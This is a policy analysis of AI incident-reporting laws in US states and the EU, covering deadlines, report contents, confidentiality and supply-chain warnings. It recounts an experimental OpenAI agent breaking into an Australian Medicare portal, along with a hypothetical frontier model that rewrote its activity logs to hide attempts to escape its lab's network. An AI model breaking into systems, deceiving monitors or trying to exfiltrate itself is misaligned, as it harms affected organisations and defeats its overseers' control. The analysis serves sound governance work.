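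Under Colorado's 2024 law, a notice had to include "reasonably foreseeable" risks, even those the developer had carelessly missed, but this constructive knowledge standard did not apply to the notice's timing. California's "discovering" also seems to require actual knowledge. Illinois applies an objective test to what a developer concludes from the facts it has, but not to whether it should have learned those facts, so a developer that never opened its alerts could argue that it had learned nothing on which to base a belief.

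A legislature could close this gap by following the health-privacy rules, which treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known of it "by exercising reasonable diligence". Under that wording, a developer could not delay its reporting deadline by leaving its alerts unread.

There are good objections to applying the same standard to AI. After an incident, investigators can search for the one alert that mattered, but the engineers had thousands of alerts and no reason to pick that one. A developer that logs everything also holds more evidence of what it should have noticed than one that logs little. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour by its agents. The review used around 7,000 dedicated processors and cost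 more than $500,000 a day. It would be unreasonable to treat the company as having known everything in that data from the day it was stored.

A fairer rule would apply constructive knowledge only after a warning. Once a developer had received a serious alert or a complaint, the law would treat it as knowing whatever a prompt investigation would have found, but it would not have to know what was in every log. US consumer-product law already works roughly this way.

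### How older rules limit delay

If a reporting deadline runs from the date a company concludes that it has a reportable risk or incident, the company can postpone the deadline by delaying that conclusion. It can do this without anyone lying, by running tests too small to settle anything, keeping a finding marked "preliminary", asking for a second legal opinion or referring the decision to a committee that meets once a month. Three older regimes have had to deal with the same behaviour.

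In its breach-notification guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, treats a company as "aware" of a breach when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that personal data has been compromised. After an alert or a tip, the company may take "a short period of investigation" before it counts as aware, but it must start promptly and must already have systems that can detect breaches. A company that loses an unencrypted memory stick is aware when it realises the stick is missing, even if it cannot tell whether anyone has read the files. The company does the detailed investigation after it sends the first notice.

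The AI Act uses the same word, so European regulators may well read it the same way, though the guidelines do not bind them on AI. The approach would work well for a stolen model but less well for biased software, because "short" has no defined length and a fair investigation of hiring results may have to wait until more people apply for jobs.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission sets time limits for investigating a possible defect. Its regulations treat a firm as having information once that information reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. They ordinarily allow five days for the information to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting. An investigation should take no more than ten days unless the firm can show that it reasonably needs longer. Weekends and holidays do not count in either period. After the ten days,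 the Commission treats the firm as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found by then, so a firm that ignores a complaint about an overheating heater is treated as knowing about any fault that such an investigation would have revealed.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents counts the reporting deadline from the day a listed company determines that an incident is "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. Because this lets the company choose the starting date, the rule also requires it to make the determination "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident". In the document that accompanied the rule, the Commission gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as putting off a board committee's meeting past the time it normally takes to convene, or lengthening internal deadlines during an incident to buy time.

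Counting from a company's determination suits investors, who don't need a report of every failed break-in, but it is a poor model for AI safety. People may be at risk while the company deliberates, and an incident that doesn't matter to shareholders may still matter to a hospital. The consumer-product rule is the best fit of the three because it gives a company time to check a doubtful signal, but that time runs out even if the company doesn't investigate. Ten days would be enough to investigate the age gap if the seller already had the data, and the seller could ask for longer if it did not.

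### A hiring example

Suppose a state adopts Colorado's old wording, and a seller releases its hiring software there in 2027. The software selects 40% of applicants under fifty and 28% of applicants over fifty. The ratio of the two rates is 0.28 ÷ 0.40, or 0.70. US federal agencies published a rule of thumb in 1978 that a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of adverse impact. They wrote it for race, sex and ethnic group, but analysts apply it to age too.

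A ratio doesn't show how many people it is based on. In the seller's first test, on 7 April, the software selects 20 of 50 younger applicants and 14 of 50 older ones. The standard error measures how much the gap between the two rates would vary by chance between samples. The software selects 34% of all the applicants, so the standard error is √(0.34 × 0.66 × 2/50), or about 0.095. The gap of 0.12 is about 1.3 standard errors. Software that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in five.

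In the second test, on 18 August, each group has 500 applicants, and the software selects 200 from one and 140 from the other. The rates and the ratio have not changed, but the standard error has fallen to about 0.030, so the gap is now about four standard errors. Chance alone would produce such a gap about once in 16,000 tests. The US Supreme Court suggested in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977) that chance is a doubtful explanation for a difference of more than two or three standard deviations, and this gap exceeds that threshold.

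The first test does not show that the software was fair in April. Even if the true rates were 40% and 28%, a test with only 50 applicants in each group would find a difference of less than two standard errors about three times in four. A seller that preferred not to discover anything could run small tests every month and truthfully record that none was conclusive.

On 16 June, between the two tests, an employer complained that the software had been unlawfully rejecting its older applicants, and enclosed its figures. If results had arrived at a steady rate since April, the seller would have had about 287 in each group by then. At the same selection rates, the gap between the groups would have been about three standard errors. The seller could have confirmed the complaint that afternoon by testing the results it had, but it did not run a test until August.

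| Date in 2027 | What happened | Ninety days end |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | The software costs the first older applicant a job | 7 June |
| 7 April | First test, with 50 in each group | 6 July |
| 29 April | Unexamined results pass two standard errors | 28 July |
| 16 June | The employer complains | 14 September |
| 1 July | End of a ten-working-day investigation into the complaint | 29 September |
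| 18 August | Second test, with 500 in each group | 16 November |
| 1 September | Engineers find the faulty line of code | 30 November |
| 22 September | Managers decide that the law requires notice | 21 December |

The possible deadlines are more than six months apart. Under Colorado's wording, 14 September is the strongest candidate for the date of discovery, because the employer's report alleged actual discrimination and its figures made it credible. The seller would then have missed the deadline eight days before its managers met to discuss it.

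If the employer had written only that the scores looked odd, the seller could have argued that the period started on 18 August and ended on 16 November. If a legislature adopted the consumer-product rule, the start would move back to 1 July, because a diligent seller would have done the calculations by then. Colorado's wording did not require the seller to know the cause, so the seller could not count from 1 September or 22 September, although it might claim that it needed its lawyers to tell it whether the gap was unlawful.

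The date of 29 April is weaker than it looks, because a seller that rechecks its results every week has many chances to see a gap of more than two standard errors by luck. A law that started the deadline at the first such gap would produce a fair number of false alarms. It would be better to decide in advance how often to test and how large a gap should lead to an investigation.

### A frontier example

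The same exercise for a frontier model involves days and hours. Suppose a laboratory uses an unreleased model to manage its own servers. At 3 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March 2027, a monitor flags activity logs that do not match the network traffic. A week later, an investigator finds that the model has been rewriting the logs to hide its attempts to get out of the laboratory's network. Engineers confirm this by rerunning the task, and a committee of managers eventually decides that the event is a critical safety incident. Assume that the event meets the deception clause.

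| Possible starting point | Date and time | 72 hours end | 15 days end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor flags the logs | Tuesday 2 March, 3 a.m. | Friday 5 March, 3 a.m. | Wednesday 17 March |
| An investigator finds the rewritten logs | Tuesday 9 March, 3 p.m. | Friday 12 March, 3 p.m. | Wednesday 24 March |
| Engineers confirm the deception | Monday 15 March, 5 p.m. | Thursday 18 March, 5 p.m. | Tuesday 30 March |
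| The committee decides | Thursday 25 March, noon | Sunday 28 March, noon | Friday 9 April |

Illinois's 72-hour period probably starts on 9 March, when the investigator learns enough to support a reasonable belief, so the report is due on the afternoon of 12 March. California's fifteen-day period probably starts on 9 or 15 March, depending on how sure a developer must be, so the report is due on 24 or 30 March. If California instead counted from the alert and Illinois from the confirmation, the fifteen-day report would be due a day before the 72-hour one, but neither state is likely to read its law exactly that way.

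If New York counts from a determination, the developer could argue for 28 March. The state would want to know why the committee took ten days to decide after the engineers had confirmed the facts. The safest course is to report to all three states by 12 March, mark the findings as provisional and correct them later.

A developer that waits to report should at least be able to explain why. It should record who saw the alert and when, who opened the investigation, what the evidence showed each day, and who decided whether it was enough to require a report. Without these records, a regulator will have to reconstruct the dates from emails and system logs, and will have little reason to choose the latest one as the date of discovery.

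### The Medicare portal breach

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal in June 2026, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The government has since published correspondence that establishes most of the dates. OpenAI had been training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products, and did not intend to release it. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in parts of Victoria, according to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

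The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It was still 18 June in California, which is probably why some reports give that date. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out this timeline using documents tabled in parliament. The agent ran commands and retrieved internal files, but OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

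OpenAI does not appear to have noticed the Medicare breach at the time. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it began to review its earlier training and testing for other affected organisations. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company therefore learned of the breach by that date at the latest, and presumably before the team documented it.

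OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and 29 days after 12 August. It used the agency's address for tips from the public about security flaws. Staff first saw the email at 2.12 p.m. the next day, in a routine check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator first heard of the breach nine days after the email, so the government was responsible for some of the delay.

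Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it contacted the affected organisations, Information Age reports. He said OpenAI should have informed them much sooner and had learned to share even partial information. Kwon also said staff chose the inbox because they saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI has since changed its policy so that it reports such incidents immediately.

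The first notice was inaccurate despite the wait for more facts. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). By Gibson's account of that statement, the model had retrieved credentials. An agency that relied on the email might have put off changing its credentials. A short notice in mid-August that marked the question of credentials as open would have been more useful.

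OpenAI could reasonably have needed a few days in August to check that the activity was real and to identify the agency, but it is hard to see why it needed 29. The European guidelines allow a company to investigate whether a breach has happened, and OpenAI had already written this breach up. It still deserves some credit for looking. Kwon agreed with the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email, and a rule that treated the company as having known since June would have given it less reason to search its old logs.

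No Australian deadline applied, but those used elsewhere give a sense of how late the notice was:

| Deadline | Counted from the breach, 19 June | Counted from OpenAI's record, 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 22 June | 15 August |
| 15 days | 4 July | 27 August |
| 90 days | 17 September | 10 November |

OpenAI would have missed both shorter deadlines, counting from either date. It would have met a ninety-day limit with a week to spare, even counting from the breach, but it might still have violated Colorado's requirement to avoid "unreasonable delay".

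Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said publicly in September that OpenAI had taken too long (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). The government also commissioned a review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published as *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review found that the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "were inadequate", though it called the company's later cooperation constructive. It recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome a mandatory regime.

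On 10 November the government accepted all eighteen of the review's recommendations. It announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislation should follow in 2027. The announcement did not define "rapidly" in days or specify when the period would start. In the Medicare case, counting from the breach instead of from OpenAI's record of it would have made any deadline 54 days earlier.

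## Writing the report and controlling how it is used

A company that waits until it fully understands an incident will usually miss its deadline, so it has to write its first report before it has all the facts. The American frontier laws make this easier by requiring very little. The EU requires far more but spreads it over several reports. In both places the company's lawyers will want to know who can read the report and whether an injured person could use it in court.

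### What each law requires

The California Legislature specified four items for the state's reporting form: the date of the incident, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* lists the same four. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* also requires the state's form to include all four, but it requires developers to report only the first three. A developer that left the internal-use question blank might not break the Illinois act, though it would gain little.

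Section 1422 also removes most of the doubt about when New York's deadline starts. The 72 hours run from determining that an incident has occurred "or" from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A developer should count from whichever comes first, because the second starting point would almost never matter if developers could choose the later date. In practice, this makes New York's deadline the same as Illinois's.

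The EU has two forms for reporting serious AI incidents. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for high-risk products such as hiring software. The other form is for the largest general-purpose models, and act legal lists the nine items that their developers must eventually provide.

| | California, New York and Illinois | EU draft form, high-risk systems | EU form, largest models |
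|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Date of the incident | Start, end, detection, and when the company realised it had to report | Start and end, or best estimates |
| What happened | Short, plain statement | What went wrong, the effects and the likely cause | Chain of events, and evidence of the model's part in it |
| Why it is reportable | Reasons | Tick-box for the type of harm | Harm, and who suffered it |
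| People affected | No | Estimated number of users | Victims or affected group |
| Response | No | Repairs so far and investigations planned | Response so far, and what the authorities should do |
| Root cause | No | Final report | After the initial report |
| Related near misses | No | No | After the initial report |

The draft high-risk form fits physical products better than software. It has fields for a lot number and a firmware version, and once refers to the company as a "manufacturer". A more serious problem is that the field for people affected counts only users. The users of hiring software are employers, so a seller could truthfully enter "3" for a fault that had marked down two thousand applicants. Sidhu and colleagues also criticise this focus on users, and their template has a separate line for affected people who are not users.

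The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes a common list of criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. OECD staff cut 88 possible criteria to 29, of which seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident. The framework covers more affected groups than the Commission's form, including children and trade unions. It also separates direct causes from contributing factors, such as people relying too heavily on a system. No company has to complete it unless a government adopts it, and a company with three days to report would struggle to fill in 29 fields. The list is more useful to a regulator comparing a few hundred incidents later.

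### What a company can know on the first day

In the earlier example of the emergency caller, the provider of the ranking software can learn within hours which version of the software was used, when the call came in, where it was placed in the queue and when the ambulance arrived. It can't yet know how many other calls the software ranked wrongly, or whether a faster ambulance would have saved the man.

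A developer's first explanation of an incident may also be wrong. If an AI system that assesses emergency calls misses a heart attack, engineers might suspect last week's update, then find a month later that the training data contained few callers who described a heart attack as nausea. A regulator that insisted on a root cause within ten days would get either a guess or a late report. The suspected cause is still useful on the first day, because other ambulance services can go back to the previous version while the engineers keep investigating.

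The Commission requires a likely cause first and leaves the root cause to the final report. Sidhu and colleagues call this an iterative approach to reporting, but they warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers. In their template, the reporter describes what the system did without explaining it. A separate section covers suspected causes, with boxes for problems in the data, the model, the way people used the system and the company's management.

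The most useful feature of their template is that reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The Commission's draft does not define the end of an incident, but they define it as the date when the system returned to normal. This definition works for a power failure, but with faulty hiring software the incident would end on the day of the repair, even though the rejected applicants still had no jobs.

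A company should also preserve its evidence on the first day. act legal points out that the relevant information is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a developer learns of an incident. If a log is missing, the company may never learn the root cause.

### A model first notice

Consider again the laboratory whose unreleased model rewrote its activity logs. An investigator discovered this at 3 p.m. on Tuesday 9 March 2027, so the Illinois report is due by 3 p.m. on Friday. The laboratory could send this notice to all three states:

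> Critical safety incident: first notice, sent 10 a.m. on Friday 12 March 2027
>
> Date: A monitor flagged the activity on 2 March (known). It probably began in late February (estimated).
>
> Why we are reporting: An unreleased frontier model appears to have deceived us to defeat our monitoring. We were not testing it for deception. It was also trying to leave our network, so we believe the incident may demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.
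>
> What happened: The model manages some of our servers. It rewrote at least 14 entries in its activity log (known). The original entries recorded attempts to connect to outside computers. We have checked network traffic for 2 to 9 March and found no successful connection. We have not yet checked February (unknown).
>
> Internal use: Yes.
>
> Current danger: We shut the model down at 4 p.m. on 9 March. We know of no imminent danger to anyone.
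>
> Cause: Unknown. We have preserved the logs and will rerun the task.
>
> Next report: 26 March, or at once if we find an outside connection. Our incident manager answers the number below at any hour.

The first four entries satisfy the state laws, and the rest are voluntary. The sentences about network traffic matter most because they show which days the laboratory has checked. In its first email about the Medicare breach, OpenAI reported no evidence that its model had accessed credentials, and that turned out to be wrong. An official who reads this notice can see that the laboratory has not finished checking network traffic from February.

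The follow-up should answer the questions that a short summary leaves out. Arnold and Llerena list about a dozen for the Hugging Face break-in, some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper. Applied to the laboratory, the main ones are:

- How hard was it to get out of the network, and were the usual protections switched on?
- What had staff told the model to do, and did anything in the task reward an escape?
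- How did this version differ from the models the public can use?
- Why did a week pass between the alert and the investigator's finding?
- Had anything similar happened before?
- How much work did it take to stop the model, and is any harm continuing?
- When will the laboratory restart it, and with what new safeguards?

The answers could completely change an official's view of the danger. A model that used unsecured access after staff told it to finish at any cost is less alarming than one that found an unknown flaw without being prompted.

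None of the three states requires the laboratory to answer. All three let a developer amend its report if it learns more, but none requires it to, and their reporting sections don't expressly let the agencies demand an amended report. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to be able to investigate and to set rules for what reports contain. The fuller account could still wait until the repair was finished, roughly as it does in the EU.

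### What a company may leave out

The Illinois act lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents it publishes if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the originals for five years. This right does not cover incident reports, but the states protect secrets in those reports by restricting who can see them. A report seldom needs to include secrets. The laboratory's notice, for example, explains the incident without revealing anything about how the model works.

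Security details need more care. Suppose the model had escaped through an unrepaired flaw in widely used software. The notice should mention the flaw and whether the software's maker knows about it, but leave out the working method of attack. Several agencies may end up with copies of the notice, and the theft of any one copy would expose the method. The developer can offer the details separately through a secure channel.

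Third, the report should leave out legal advice. A lawyer's memo on whether the deception clause applies is privileged, but facts such as when the model changed its logs are not. Most American courts hold that a company that gives a privileged document to a regulator gives up the privilege against everyone else. The company should therefore have engineers write a factual timeline, keep it separate from the legal analysis, and base the report on the timeline.

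That separation is hard because the states require "the reasons the incident qualifies". To give them, the developer has to apply a legal definition to its own conduct, and its lawyers will probably write that sentence. The developer can list the facts that match each part of the definition and call its conclusion provisional, as the laboratory did.

### Who may see the report

| | California | New York | Illinois |
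|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Officials may pass it to | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Annual summaries begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

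In Illinois, the report goes directly to the official who can sue the developer, while in New York, the office that receives it must consider sending it to the attorney general. Before passing a report on, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York officials may consider those risks but don't have to.

Opting to follow an approved federal reporting standard could change who sees a developer's reports. New York would still require the developer to send it a copy at the same time as it reports to the federal government. California and Illinois can approve a federal standard that doesn't require developers to report to the state, so their officials might never see the report.

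The annual summaries must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. They will be hard to keep anonymous because so few companies train models this large. If California reported one theft of model weights that led to an injury, most people in the industry could guess whose they were. A cautious official might therefore publish only a total. New York's and Illinois's summaries must also include any recommended changes to the law, which may be more informative than the numbers.

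Arnold and Llerena object most strongly to limits on sharing the assessments that developers make of their own internal use of models. They argue that these assessments may contain the first signs of a danger to national security and would do little good "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". California and Illinois authorise officials to pass on incident reports but have no matching provision for internal-use assessments, which only staff with a "specific need to know" may read. Of the three states, only New York lets its office share both.

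There are good reasons to keep reports confidential. A developer that expects to see its report in a newspaper will write as little as the law allows, and a detailed account of an escape could help someone reproduce it. Arnold and Llerena accept this and want clear rules to protect companies' secrets. They object that the state has already done most of the work of getting a report once it exists, and an agency with little authority may be unable to act on it. They also point to the AI Act's provision for sharing information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements, which could let European officials warn American ones.

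Sharing reports among governments is easier to justify than publishing them, since it puts few secrets at risk. But after the Hugging Face break-in, researchers, rival companies' employees and sceptics on the internet examined the published facts and raised questions that officials had not. Secrecy would prevent such scrutiny, while publishing a redacted account after the repair would preserve much of its benefit.

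### How a report can be used against the company

The exemptions from public-records laws stop a journalist from obtaining a report through a records request, but an injured person may still be able to obtain it in a lawsuit. American courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it, and the reporting sections of the three state laws give developers no immunity. Illinois gives nobody a right to sue over a breach of its act, but section 30 preserves every remedy under existing law, so a patient hurt in a cyberattack could still sue the developer for negligence.

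The dates in an incident report may harm the developer more than the description of the incident. The draft EU form records when a company detected the incident, when it realised that it had to report it and when it submitted the form, so a regulator can calculate the delay. In a negligence case, the same dates could show, for example, that a developer knew of a danger for three weeks while customers kept using the product.

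Companies can reduce this risk with careful wording. The Commission's draft form states that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident, or even that the report is complete or accurate. The company also affirms that the information is correct to the best of its knowledge. These statements are compatible because a company can believe what it writes and still be wrong. According to act legal, the Commission takes the same view of reports on the largest models, but act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. Such a disclaimer makes it harder to present a report as a confession, but the facts remain in the report.

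In New York, Governor Hochul suggested a narrower protection when she signed the RAISE Act. In her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she said that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting on a model that an unaffiliated company had modified. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, saw this as a way to soften liability. Section 1422 has no such provision, but it doesn't need one, because a developer can always write that it has no access to the other company's logs.

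A careful developer should not be in violation just because its first notice proves wrong. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its own safety framework, but makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer can rely on that exception more easily if it says which facts are uncertain.

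### Cure periods and safe harbours

A legislature that wants candid reports can promise leniency to companies that make them. Colorado's replacement law does this with its sixty-day cure period, which works reasonably well for a missing document or a faulty line of code. It would work poorly for incident reports, because a company that has missed a 72-hour deadline can't go back and meet it.

A more promising approach is a safe harbour, which shields a company from some penalties if it reports in the prescribed way. American aviation has used one since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a flight rule can report it within ten days to a system run by NASA, which removes the names. The Federal Aviation Administration may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it usually waives the fine or licence suspension. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots with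 a recent violation on their record.

Aviation's reporting system has two features that AI developers would find hard to copy. NASA receives thousands of reports from individual pilots, so removing a name hides the author, while a report about a frontier model identifies one of a handful of companies. NASA also has no power to punish pilots, whereas in Illinois the attorney general both receives the report and brings the lawsuit. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats whether reports go to a regulator or another agency as one of the main design questions, along with the anonymity of reporters.

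A waiver copied from aviation would also exclude accidents. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, so the waiver would cover little beyond deception. It would do more good for voluntary reports of near misses, because companies have no duty to report those and strong reasons not to.

A waiver could still change a developer's decision in one common situation. Suppose an incident in Illinois also reveals that the developer broke its own safety framework, which is a separate violation. If the developer reports the incident, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the framework. If it doesn't report and the state finds out, it risks up to $4 million ($1 million for one violation and $3 million for the other, assuming a court treats the second as a "subsequent" violation). If the probability of being caught is *p*, the expected penalty for not reporting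 is at most 4*p* million dollars, which is less than $1 million whenever *p* is below 25%.

If the state waived the framework penalty for developers that reported on time, reporting would cost them nothing in fines, and any chance of being caught would make silence more expensive. This calculation excludes lawsuits and lost customers, which probably matter more to a company of this size. A waiver should not affect injured people's claims, so those concerns would remain.

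### Penalties and who can seek them

California's maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's original bill would have allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. In each state, only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

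A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales. The American penalties are therefore unlikely to deter a large developer by themselves, though a public lawsuit over a hidden incident might.

From January, Illinois will require every large developer to file a statement naming three people the state can contact, and to pay a share of the cost of running the act. The agency can impose a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file, after a hearing and without going to court. The sum is trivial, but officials will at least have a list of the companies that ought to be reporting.

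### Finding out about unreported incidents

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She also told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for a report when it passed, Mission Local reports. This makes any lack of reports harder to interpret, because developers could comply fully and still have nothing to report.

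Employees are the most likely source of a tip. In Illinois, a developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state about a danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe what they report. Hiding a reportable incident is a violation, so an engineer who told the state about a hidden incident would be protected. The developer can't use a contract to prevent the disclosure, and the engineer can call the attorney general's workplace hotline.

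Large developers in Illinois must also have an anonymous internal channel for employees' disclosures. They must send an employee who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, and show the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter, except any director the employee has accused. Davis Wright Tremaine considers these internal duties stronger than those in the other two states. But a quarterly summary would reach the board long after a 72-hour deadline had passed. Someone has to read the tips every day, because a tip may give the company enough facts to start the 72-hour period.

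California's protections are narrower. They cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they might not cover a technician who noticed altered logs. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments restricted eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The technician could still report a suspected violation under California's general whistleblower law, but might not know whether the incident was reportable.

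Companies' own policies fill only some of the gaps. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven developers and found that four (Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI) explicitly described a way for employees to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. The other developers may have internal channels that they don't publish.

Outside auditors could catch what employees miss, for example by comparing a developer's security records with its reports to find a missing one. Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of trouble with their models, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), so they could not easily claim to have overlooked an incident that newspapers had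 covered for a month.

So far, victims and journalists have done much of this work. Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI did, and Reuters revealed the attack on the German wiki site. Both incidents affected someone outside the company. If an incident stays inside a laboratory, no outside victim can complain, so the state would depend on an employee or, in Illinois, an auditor to disclose it.

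California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, Mission Local reports. The state's emergency office had concluded that SB 53 did not require a report, so he will probably have to rely on other law, such as the state's rules on unfair business practices or computer crime. He could still obtain more information than an incident report would have contained, because attorneys general can usually compel a company to hand over documents. Members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI with little success.

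It also illustrates developers' main worry about reporting. OpenAI had no clear legal duty to disclose its role in the break-in, but it did, and an investigation followed. Arnold and Llerena warn that while disclosure remains mostly voluntary, companies that come forward will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Bonta also enforces SB 53, and the emergency office's view may not bind him. If the documents show more deception by the agents than was public in August, he could decide that OpenAI should have filed a report after all.

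## Warning deployers, other developers and affected outsiders

If ten companies have built hiring products on a faulty model, those companies and the employers they sell to could act the same day, but only if someone warns them. A state agency that receives an incident report cannot switch off the model and probably has no list of the companies that built on it.

### How one flaw passes through three companies

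Suppose the seller of the hiring software builds its next version on a laboratory's general-purpose model. In January 2028 the laboratory updates the model, and the updated model starts to treat a long career as a sign of outdated skills. A supermarket chain uses the software to rank applicants for managers' jobs, and older applicants start to place lower.

| | What it can detect | What it can do | Whom EU law requires it to warn |
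|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Bias in its own tests, but not who got a job | Repair or withdraw the model | The seller, through updated documentation; the AI Office after a serious incident, if the model is among the largest |
| Seller | Lower scores for older applicants since the update | Return to the old version or change its scoring | Distributors, the supermarket and the authorities |
| Supermarket | Fewer older managers hired | Stop using the software and review rejected applications | The seller and the authorities |
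| Applicant | One rejection | Complain | Nobody |

Only the laboratory can fix the flaw for everyone, but it doesn't see who gets hired. The supermarket has that information but cannot tell whether the model, the seller's scoring rules or its own interviewers caused the change. The seller can best find the cause, because it can run December's applications through both versions of the model and compare the scores.

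The supermarket therefore has to send its hiring figures up the chain before anyone can find the flaw, and the warning has to come back down to all ten sellers, nine of which the supermarket has never dealt with. Sidhu and colleagues add that developers and deployers may both be unable to detect harm that is spread thinly over many people. They then depend on complaints from people who, like the applicant, each see only one decision.

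### Notices up and down the chain in the EU

The EU AI Act divides these warnings among several articles.

| Article | Who must give notice | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20(1) | A provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its EU representative | Must correct the system immediately; no separate limit for the notice |
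| 20(2) | A provider that learns its system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | Market surveillance authorities | Immediately |
| 24(4) | A distributor of a system that poses such a danger | The provider or importer, and the authorities | Immediately |
| 26(5) | A deployer with reason to think that normal use may pose such a danger | The provider or distributor, and the authority | Without undue delay; must also suspend use |
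| 26(5) | A deployer that identifies a serious incident | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
| 53(1)(b) | The developer of a general-purpose model | Companies that build on it | Must keep documentation up to date; no fixed period |

Article 20 applies before anyone has suffered harm, unlike the serious-incident duty in Article 73. If the seller's January comparison shows an age gap, the seller has reason to think it has breached Article 9 by failing to control a known risk to fundamental rights. It must correct the system and tell the supermarket even if no applicant has yet missed out on a job.

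Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a supermarket, to tell the seller first. Colorado's repealed law lacked this duty, its worst omission, so an employer could report discrimination to the state without ever telling the developer.

None of these duties sets a deadline in days. "Immediately" is stricter than fifteen days on paper, but a regulator would have to argue about what it meant in each case. Breaking these duties carries the same maximum fine as breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The duties on providers, distributors and deployers start on 2 December 2027 for hiring software, and the exemption for older systems applies to those duties too. The duty on model developers has applied since August 2025.

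The chain is weakest between the seller and the laboratory. No article expressly requires the seller to tell the laboratory that its model is biased, so the seller could return to the old version, warn its own customers and leave the other nine sellers with the flaw. Article 89 lets the seller complain to the AI Office that the laboratory has broken the Act, but a complaint is a slow way to send a warning. In the other direction, the laboratory must describe its model's capabilities and limitations. A signatory of the Code of Practice must also normally answer a seller's request for further information within fourteen days, but the seller has to know what to ask.

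Contracts can fill some of this gap. Article 25(4) requires the seller and the laboratory to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the seller needs to comply with the Act. It doesn't mention warnings about flaws, but the seller could ask for a clause that requires each side to report a serious flaw within, say, two working days. A small seller may have little power to negotiate with a laboratory that offers everyone the same terms.

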